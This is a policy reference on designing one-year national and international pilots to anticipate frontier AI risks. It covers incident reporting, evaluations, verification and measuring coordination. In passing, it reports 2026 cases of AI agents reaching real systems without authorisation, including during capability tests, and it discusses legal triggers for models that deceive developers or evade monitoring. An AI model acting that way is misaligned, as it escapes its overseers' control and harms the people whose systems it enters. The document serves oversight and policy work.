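# One-Year Pilots for Anticipating Frontier AI Risks: How Countries Run Them Alone and Together

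## What a one-year pilot is and where countries start from

A pilot is a small trial of a governance arrangement, with a fixed end date, stated aims, and a decision at the end on whether to keep the arrangement. Governments run pilots when they suspect they need a rule or procedure but do not yet know how to write it. Many are in that position with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human intervention.

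A one-year pilot is an arrangement that lapses after twelve months unless someone renews it. It can have legal force. For example, two governments might agree to warn each other of serious AI incidents for a year. They would list the events that either side must report, name the officials who will take the calls, and set the month in which ministers decide whether to continue. By contrast, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, is permanent. It stays in force until legislators change it, whether or not anyone has checked that it works.

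A voluntary pledge needs a test and a date for reviewing the result to become a pilot. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. A pilot can still be voluntary, and many depend on firms or governments that could withdraw.

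Research projects have a question and an end, but no official has to act on the answer. France's national AI evaluation institute advises evaluators short of time or money to settle first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. This advice appears in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A project whose team can answer those questions is close to being a pilot.

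Twelve months is a compromise. Models change fast enough that a three-year trial could end up testing arrangements for systems nobody uses any more, while a trial of a few weeks leaves little time to recruit staff and even less to learn anything. The drawback of a single year is that the worst kind of event may not happen in it. A pilot therefore has to generate its own evidence of its value, because relying on a catastrophe to provide it would probably leave the pilot with none.

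### Four ways of anticipating a harm

Anticipatory work is designed to detect or prepare for a harm before it happens or spreads. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a general framework for such work. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies that framework to AI. The framework's five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation.

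Two of these, strategic intelligence and agile regulation, matter most for pilots. Strategic intelligence means gathering early information about a technology whose effects will be large but whose timing and path are uncertain. It includes live monitoring, such as the OECD's public AI Incidents Monitor, and foresight, the structured study of possible futures. Agile regulation includes trying out rules in controlled settings. Perset and colleagues drew mainly on the OECD's own experience and described many government efforts as nascent, so their account is more useful as an overview of the tools than as evidence that they work.

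A one-year pilot can anticipate risk in four ways, and the first is to collect reports of near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late intervention. For example, an AI agent under test might try to enter a hospital's network and fail only because the password has expired. A firm reports events that meet a written trigger, and an official body compares each report with others and warns anyone running a similar system. Near misses should be more common than disasters, so the body can learn sooner.

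Existing law does little of this. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared California's frontier AI law with the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses and no means of adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

Governments can also have a model's capabilities measured before its release. An outside evaluator gets access to the unreleased model, sets it tasks such as finding flaws in software, and compares the results with a threshold set in advance. If the model reaches that threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends this kind of testing where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also acknowledges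 the method's main weakness: the same model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and test tasks, so two governments can disagree about a model only because they tested it differently.

A tabletop exercise mainly tests how people respond to an emergency. Officials talk through their response to a scripted crisis while the organisers give them new facts and watch where decisions stall. The exercise might reveal that two ministries each assume the other will call the developer, or that the contact list names someone who has retired. It finds such faults while they are still easy to fix, but it does not forecast what AI systems will do.

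Finally, a regulator can try rules on a few firms. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited setting in which a firm tests a product with a regulator's guidance and sometimes with relief from rules. The regulator learns which requirements firms can meet and which ones it cannot check, so a sandbox often helps it anticipate where a rule will fail. But a few volunteers, probably the better-behaved firms, provide weak evidence about the rest. The World Internet Conference proposes controlled pilots, including sandboxes, as the way to test evaluation methods, safeguards and incident procedures and to use the lessons in later rules.

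### The institutes and their Network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. The British and American governments announced the first ones in November 2023, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, to have their own technical capacity to evaluate the newest models, TIME reported. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and remains the federal body that evaluates frontier models.

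These institutes take measurements but mostly cannot compel action. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that almost every government evaluation body there lacked the power to act on its findings. A pilot built around such a body therefore also needs a regulator or ministry that can act on the results.

The institutes' joint forum grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit that May. The forum, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), issued its mission statement and began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the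 only member that did not sign the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy signed it but have no seats of their own. China is not a member, although developers in China and the United States build most of the leading models.

The United States was the first chair of the international AI safety network, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership stayed the same.

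The new name describes the work fairly well. By its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the Network had completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable, and its members planned to work on agents next. The Network is not politically neutral. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting American values and countering authoritarian influence among CAISI's aims there. A government that urgently needs to warn another about an uncontrolled agent on its networks needs a separate channel, because evaluation science is different work from crisis communication.

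### Why 2026 made the matter pressing

During 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems in several countries without authorisation. The cases include a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one involving a Medicare portal. In July, AISI and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people while evaluators were testing their capabilities. Schwab and colleagues cite a count of nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs at AISI alone. This is a problem for anyone who plans to anticipate harm by testing, because the agents took these actions during the tests themselves. On 13 October, Report.az reported, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Henna Virkkunen,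 the EU's technology chief, took a different view, having told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

### Where 24 countries stood in August 2026

The World Internet Conference published a survey of national readiness in November 2026, the month China's premier, Li Qiang, opened its Wuzhen Summit in eastern China (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026). Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the survey with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Conference's staff and Zeng's two institutions. The wider list of contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution.

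The largely Chinese writing group assessed China along with the other countries, but its method somewhat limits the room for favouritism. For each country, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists. The answers feed 22 indicators, and published conditions determine the country's tier on each one, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The group calls an arrangement "relatively stable" if it reaches S or A. It publishes no overall country scores or ranking.

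Three of the indicators bear directly on coordination. The right-hand column gives the minimum for tier A, and so for counting as relatively stable.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | Minimum for tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | 6 of 24 | An official AI incident channel, a formal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of handling a specific incident |
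| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 | Part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, plus either an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI or a jointly issued warning or guide |
| Participation in international mechanisms | 14 of 24 | Part in multilateral AI governance since 2024, full membership of the international AI standards committee, and one further engagement such as hosting a summit |

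Fourteen countries take part in international mechanisms, though that indicator mostly measures attendance. Only seven have stable arrangements for warning each other and rehearsing together, and a country can be one of them by joining a regional cybersecurity drill with an AI scenario and co-signing some guidance, without a permanent channel to any other government. On incident reporting, despite the indicator's name, a country can reach tier A without collecting any near misses, and even tier S if it meets the other conditions.

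The survey measures the other ways of anticipating risk less directly. Fewer than 40 percent of the countries had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and system-level evaluation, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or a whole system misbehave. None of the 22 indicators covers sandboxes.

The low counts may be too low. The researchers used only public information, and a "no" means that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a confidential warning line between two governments would not count. General cybersecurity rules did not count either unless they mentioned AI, yet Schwab and colleagues found that duties to report AI incidents often run through channels that governments had built for older regimes. Some countries with poor marks may therefore have a channel that would work well when needed. However, the treatment of EU law can inflate the counts,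 because directly applicable law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, and a single regulation can raise the marks of all three.

The study covers laws and institutions up to 31 August 2026, and exercises, enforcement and responses to incidents from January 2024 to the same date. The sample leans towards richer countries, with thirteen high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three in lower income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). It includes eight of the Network's ten members, leaving out Kenya and the European Union as a body. The World Internet Conference warns against extending the findings to other countries.

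Schwab and colleagues, using a different sample and method, reached much the same view. Of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Governments in those jurisdictions that want to test a model before release will therefore rely on the developer's consent, at least for the length of a pilot.

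## Choosing a pilot and deciding how to judge it

A government with one year and a small team has to choose between quite different trials. Making the choices in a fixed order helps: the decision that the pilot should inform, the legal authority for it, who holds the necessary information, which partners to invite, and what the consequences of failure would be. Officials who start with the partners, as they may be tempted to do at summits, risk designing a pilot to suit those partners.

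### What to settle before inviting anyone

The decision should fit in one sentence with a date, such as "In December the digital ministry will make near-miss reporting compulsory if voluntary reports have led to at least three warnings that operators acted on." The threshold of three is debatable, but the pilot could fall short of it. "Improve international cooperation on AI safety" is useless as an aim because no result could count against it.

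IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed five criteria in 2026 for choosing early measures against the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. The same criteria can be used to choose pilots. A measure should target serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, bring some benefit even if the feared risk never appears, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. A near-miss reporting pilot would probably be useful even if the feared risk never appeared, since it should turn up ordinary security faults. But if only careful firms volunteer, only they will have embarrassing reports on file, which could put them at a disadvantage.

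Officials should next check their legal authority, because they need to know what they may do with information before they ask for it. They should establish whether the office can keep a firm's report confidential, pass it to a foreign government, or require anything from firms. Britain's AISI has no statutory mandate to test models before release and does so by agreement with developers. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this arrangement depends on developers continuing to agree. A ministry with no new powers can still send test messages to a partner or compare judgements on invented cases. Exchanging real incident reports may require a written agreement between governments and the consent of the firms concerned. If getting these would take half the year, the ministry should choose a different pilot.

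The people who know what happened in an incident often work outside the office that serves as the official contact point. A developer has the logs of its agents, a cloud company has records of the chips a customer used, and a hospital may be the first to notice the harm. Public health has had a similar problem, although its experience is not evidence about AI. Under the International Health Regulations, every country has a National Focal Point, an office that notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) of possible emergencies. Officials from 121 countries answered *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* in late 2019. Most knew how to notify the WHO, but they reported limited access to important ministries in their own governments, or a lack of cooperation from them. Before launching an AI pilot, a government could use one past incident to check whether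 its proposed office could have obtained the facts, from whom, and how quickly.

### Like-minded partners, a broad group or a rival

A few like-minded partners are the quickest to work with because they usually already have secure lines and some trust. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine others, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Two or three members of such a group could probably agree on an incident form within weeks. But the next serious incident may start in a country outside the group, and a procedure that works among like-minded partners may fail between countries that distrust each other.

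A broad group has more political legitimacy but works more slowly. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off for bodies that write scientific reports, whose purpose also becomes less clear as membership widens. Its extreme case is the UN's climate panel, where 195 governments approve the summary line by line and a full cycle takes five to seven years. A pilot needs less agreement than a climate report, but a large group should still attempt something simple in its first year, such as a shared contact list or a set of definitions. The paper concludes that several efforts should run side by side because no single one could meet every need. For pilots, that would mean a small group trying out a method and a larger one deciding later whether to adopt it.

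A rival power is the hardest partner to work with, but some pilots are useful only if one takes part. For example, a rehearsal among allies cannot inform a decision about how two rival powers would avoid mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. There are political openings for such work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called on 19 November 2026 for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, though the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. IFP recommends using the U.S.-China AI dialogue to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

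Rivals should begin with material they can safely reveal. Test messages reveal almost nothing. Judgements on invented cases reveal a little more, because each side learns what alarms the other. Results from testing a real model could expose both the model's abilities and the test itself, so they make a poor first exchange. Most first pilots would do better with two or three like-minded partners than with rivals, using a format that others can join later.

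The harm a failed pilot could do depends on who the partners are, so it comes last. If a classification exercise goes badly, the governments lose a few days of staff time. If someone leaks a firm's report of an unpatched flaw, attackers could use it and firms may stop volunteering reports. A false alarm would be embarrassing if sent to an ally but could be dangerous if sent to a rival during a crisis. The partners should write down in advance which of these events would end the pilot early.

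### Why verification trials overrun a year

Some governments will want to go further and test whether they can verify each other's promises about AI. Verification is any process that parties to an agreement use to assess each other's compliance. Suppose two states agree that nobody will widely deploy a frontier model until it has passed a test of whether it helps users with weapons of mass destruction. Each state then needs to know that the model deployed in the other is the one that passed, but neither wants to hand over a model to prove it.

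*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that large computing clusters are used as their owners declare, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A one-year trial in a single data centre can test the check on declared uses, but it can do almost nothing to show that there are no undeclared clusters elsewhere.

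The equipment is also unfinished. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort. They rated agreements on detecting and responding to emergencies in computing "no" at the time and only "maybe" after those five years. Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. One of these, a meter built into the chip to count its operations, would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. In *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing models while they run, even "near-term" means roughly two to three years, longer than a one-year pilot. IFP's optimistic count of people working on technical verification worldwide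 was barely 50.

Some low-technology checks could start sooner. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost at once, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), but only under a tighter agreement that gave them physical access. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, but were unsure how well either would work in the most important case, when a government is determined to hide something.

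A narrow technical trial can also fit into a year. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes one run by the non-profit OpenMined, AISI and the developer Anthropic. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing their data to each other. Harack thought the approach ready for wider use with commercial models, but not for secrets that a major cyber power would work hard to steal. The participants were also cooperating, so the trial showed little about how well the approach would work if someone tried to cheat. IFP suggests a more demanding format in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. One round, covering one type of promise, is a realistic aim for a year.

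### A scale for coordination outcomes

Pilots produce many outputs (meetings, reports and statements), but a coordination outcome is a change in what governments do together. The five-step scale below is original to this reference and has no official standing.

| Step | Outcome | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact made | A log showing that the responsible official answered, preferably without advance notice |
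| 2 | Common format or method agreed | A form or test procedure that every partner has adopted |
| 3 | Reports or results exchanged | Dated material that each partner received and could use |
| 4 | A government's decision changed | A record of what the government intended to do and what it did after hearing from its partner |
| 5 | The arrangement outlasts the pilot | Staff, money and a mandate that continue after the end date |

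A leaders' statement alone gets no credit on this scale. The measurement guidance that the institutes' Network completed reaches step 2 only if the members have adopted it in their own testing.

Step 4 is the hardest to prove. Governments rarely record what they would have done otherwise, and officials who enjoyed the pilot have an incentive to say it mattered. Step 5 can mislead because arrangements sometimes survive through habit. If a committee meets for ten years without changing a decision, an evaluator should record that it reached step 5 without step 4. Evaluators should report every step separately, not just the highest one reached.

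### Measuring a small pilot

The organisers should run a baseline drill before the new arrangement begins. Officials handle an invented incident under the existing procedures while an observer records how long each step takes. The World Internet Conference survey cannot supply this baseline because it draws on public documents, which do not show how long a duty officer takes to find the right colleague on a Sunday.

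The WHO has promoted public health targets known as 7-1-7. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* (Talwar and Kirk, 2026) summarises them as detecting a threat within seven days, notifying the health authorities within one, and beginning the response within seven days of being notified. An AI pilot could time the same three intervals, though its targets would probably need to be in hours rather than days. At the end of the year, the organisers repeat the drill with a new scenario of similar difficulty. Some improvement will come from practice alone, and running both drills with a comparable office outside the pilot would help to show how much.

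To guard against hindsight bias, each official can write down predictions before the pilot starts. An official might estimate an 80 percent chance that the partner will answer a night-time message within two hours, or a 30 percent chance that any warning will lead a ministry to restrict a system. An evaluator seals the estimates and later compares them with what happened. If everyone expected the line to work and it did, the pilot has confirmed what the governments already believed, which may be less useful than a slightly surprising result.

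Test messages should arrive at random times, including nights and holidays. The log should distinguish between automatic receipts, replies from a person, and replies from someone with the authority to act. A small number of tests limits what anyone can conclude. If a partner answers all twelve monthly messages, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With weekly messages, that figure would fall to about 6 percent if all were answered.

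### Two countries and forty cases

Partners also need to know whether they understand their trigger in the same way. To find out, each country independently decides which cases from a shared set it would escalate, meaning pass to the other government as a warning. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

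Here is an invented example with 40 cases.

| | B escalates | B declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A escalates | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| A declines | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The countries agree on 30 of the 40 cases, or 75 percent. Each escalates 17 cases, or 42.5 percent. If each had chosen its 17 at random, both would escalate about 18.1 percent of cases (0.425 × 0.425) and both would decline about 33.1 percent (0.575 × 0.575), for 51.1 percent agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.49, which is conventionally considered moderate. In 22 cases at least one country escalates, and in 10 of those the other does not.

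With only 40 cases, the estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation puts the 95 percent interval at roughly 0.21 to 0.76, which runs from barely useful to good. The interval can matter more than the estimate. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking drawn from incidents. It found a kappa of 0.20 with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which does not rule out chance agreement.

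Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the two countries again agree on 30 of 40 cases, but both escalate only one and both decline 29, with the other ten split evenly as before. Agreement is still 75 percent, but kappa falls to 0.02 because two countries that decline nearly everything will often agree by chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that this distortion becomes noticeable once one category covers more than about 60 percent of cases. Organisers should therefore choose a fairly balanced set of cases, publish the full table along with kappa, and avoid comparing their kappa with one from a pilot that used different cases.

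Two countries can also agree and both be wrong. Public health has the clearest example. In 2009 Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the National Focal Points of 193 countries to use a notification test to decide which of ten fictitious events they should report to the WHO, and agreement was high. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) then checked the same test against 175 real events. An investigator applied it using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The test flagged 44 of the 46 that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not.

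Edelstein and colleagues thought this was acceptable while countries sent few notifications, since missing a real emergency would be worse. The problem came mostly from vague wording. The investigator's answers matched the experts' in 96 percent of events on restrictions to travel or trade, but in only about 50 percent on whether the event was serious. An AI trigger that relies on the word "serious" will probably have the same weakness, and one based on whether an agent reached a system outside its authorised scope should do better. The exercise also leaves out politics. An official who marks a case "escalate" on paper may hesitate when a real warning would embarrass a national company.

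Research on AI incidents gives some idea of how much agreement to expect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and on whether a case belonged among the worst, which is the judgement closest to a decision to escalate.

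Agreement can improve with practice. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) had two people label about a fifth of 156 service failures using a draft rulebook, then resolved their disagreements and revised the rules. In a later check on 31 incidents, agreement reached a kappa of 0.89. Sorting technical causes under one rulebook is easier than getting two governments to agree on what is dangerous, but the procedure transfers well. Partners can classify 40 cases early in the year, discuss the ones they disagree on, tighten the trigger's definition, and repeat the process with 40 new cases.

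### The dispute over pilots and binding rules

One objection to voluntary pilots is that they delay binding rules. A minister can tell parliament to wait for the results, and a company can cite its participation as a reason not to legislate. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from researchers who favour pilots. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, including ones that rely on voluntary corporate commitments, but they also note that leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety and have rushed products out. Ansari comes closer to making the objection, writing that Britain's voluntary approach leaves open how anyone would verify compliance if developers' participation became contested.

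American policy offers some evidence on both sides. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opinion piece *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The order rejected mandatory licensing, so it deliberately used a voluntary scheme in place of a binding one. But it did not stop legislators from drafting laws, and in the same month two members of Congress, one from each party, released a 269-page draft law on AI. The article responds to the objection by arguing that states almost always start with narrow, practical measures, as they did with aviation safety, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Those cases support the claim that small steps can come before binding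 rules, but they do not show whether the rules would have come sooner without those steps.

Trump is the most prominent person with the opposite worry, that international work on AI leads to global regulation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which worked from White House pool reports, reports instead that he opposed "robust regulation", and notes that the circulated excerpts contained no mention of a specific rule to withdraw.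 Trump objected to regulation, and a warning line that lapses after a year doesn't regulate anyone, so his objection applies to pilots only if they tend to grow into something larger.

GCSP relays an answer from Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, who would confine shared mechanisms to four extreme risks (cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems beyond their operators' control) and avoid centralised global regulation. But the same article says that "the architecture grows from there", which is what a sceptic in Washington fears. IFP argues more convincingly that if serious risks appear and governments have prepared nothing, public pressure may push them into cruder measures, such as the ban on AI data centres that some have already proposed. People who dislike heavy regulation therefore have a reason to want lighter options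 tested in advance.

Both objections are about what happens on the end date, and the founding document can address much of each. To prevent delay, it can state that the pilot does not suspend any legislation, and require officials to deliver the results to legislators by a fixed month, even if they are disappointing. To prevent creep, it can limit the pilot to named kinds of event and require each government to decide for itself whether to renew, with no automatic extension and no new common regulator. These terms will not satisfy someone who wants a licensing law this year or who objects to any international arrangement. They might be enough for a government like the present American one, which opposes global rules but takes part in joint work on testing.

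## Setting up a national incident-reporting pilot

A government can start an incident-reporting pilot without a foreign partner. It needs an office to receive reports, staff to read them, a reporting form, and a trigger (the written condition that obliges someone to report). An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to harm. A pilot meant to give early warning should also collect near misses.

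The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, defines incident reporting as formally notifying an authority after a specific event has met set criteria. Some firms also brief officials voluntarily on new capabilities or early test findings, in exchanges that the Forum says may be informal and ongoing. A pilot can include both, but the office should count them separately because frequent briefings can hide a lack of incident reports.

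### Who reports, and to whom

Developers are usually the first to see the most dangerous events. A developer can tell that its model helped someone with a weapon, or that an outsider copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it rarely learns what happened next. Whoever sees the harm may not know that a model played a part. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this detection asymmetry and argue that it justifies compulsory reporting, because developers also have the least institutional incentive to report.

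*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) would add a separate way for citizens to report. A ministry with no new powers can approximate this by signing reporting agreements with the few developers whose models people in the country use most, and by accepting voluntary reports from banks, hospitals, cloud companies, independent testers and the public.

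A national incident-reporting pilot would go beyond what most governments' laws require. In their August 2026 mapping of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 27 operative provisions on serious incident reporting and confirmed 78 absences. They divided a reporting duty into four parts: a body to report to, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a time limit and a consequence. Two of those are European, and the third is a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts. Nineteen provisions state no consequence. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, have no reporting duty, and France and Germany have only the EU's. The mapping excludes the United States, so these totals do not include California's law.

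The office can be new, or it can use an existing reporting channel from another regime, such as cybersecurity or banking supervision. Using an existing channel is quicker because the regulator already knows the firms and may have powers over them, but the channel's reporting trigger was written for a different problem. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the example of a phone company's AI spam filter that blocks legitimate messages, a failure that falls outside Indian law's focus on cyberattacks and data breaches.

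A government can use an existing reporting channel and change the conditions for filing a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did this when it told firms to file a report if their suspicion arose through generative AI or a deepfake, which also lets staff retrieve those cases later. This is probably the best option for a pilot with only twelve months.

### Deciding what counts

Official definitions of an AI incident vary in how much harm they require. The OECD's covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires death, serious harm, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Agarwal and Nene object that the EU definition would miss a phone network whose service slowly deteriorates as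 its model drifts.

Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after reviewing the reports. Reporting systems in other fields have sometimes begun with criteria so broad that the useful reports were hard to find. But nobody can list every way a new kind of system will fail, and a narrow list could exclude the unexpected failures the pilot is meant to find.

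A pilot can use a short list of events that must be reported, plus an optional "other" box. The list might contain five events: an agent reaches or tries to reach a system outside its authorised scope; someone takes model weights without permission; a model gives a real user substantial help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model evades its developer's monitoring; or an AI system plausibly contributes to a death, a serious injury or an outage of an essential service. An engineer can recognise the first four from logs before knowing whether anyone was hurt.

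### What the law already requires

A firm that joins the pilot may already have to report elsewhere. The table lists the main duties on developers in the EU and two American states.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Time limit for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force |
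| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, in use |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In force, but the main duties on these systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
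| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Close to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed the start for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported. It also redirects reports by a defined class of providers from national authorities to the European AI Office.

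When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one occurred. If a firm's lawyers take three weeks to make that determination, New York's deadline could fall later than California's.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is also narrower than its title might suggest. Gomez and colleagues report that the theft of weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but they cite section 1107 of the Labor Code, which defines incidents for whistleblower protection. The duty to report is in the Business and Professions Code, where section 22757.11 covers stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results, so their criticism applies even more strongly to that duty.

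Only one of California's four reporting triggers applies without confirmed harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, define a catastrophic risk and are not general thresholds for reporting. A loss of control that injures one person is reportable even though it reaches neither figure.

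### Ten cases and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether escalation rules would catch the incidents their drafters had in mind. They developed eight criteria from AI law and from older regimes in health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, then applied them to ten documented cases.

The criteria form a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the field, as it may for military uses. If AI helped with weapons of mass destruction, model weights were stolen or a developer lost control of an AI system, the assessor escalates the incident immediately. Otherwise, the assessor groups the incident with earlier ones that share a root cause, identifies the type of harm and scores its severity, with 4 meaning severe and 5 catastrophic. The assessor then asks whether several countries must act to contain the incident, whether permanent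 damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has exposed a fault that exists elsewhere.

The possible results are "escalate" (for incidents that need international coordination), "alert" (for those that warrant shared information or support), and "discard". A national office might still want to act on a discarded case.

Five cases escalated:

- a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool
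- sexualised deepfakes that users made with xAI's Grok, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence
- a network of websites that seeded AI training data with propaganda

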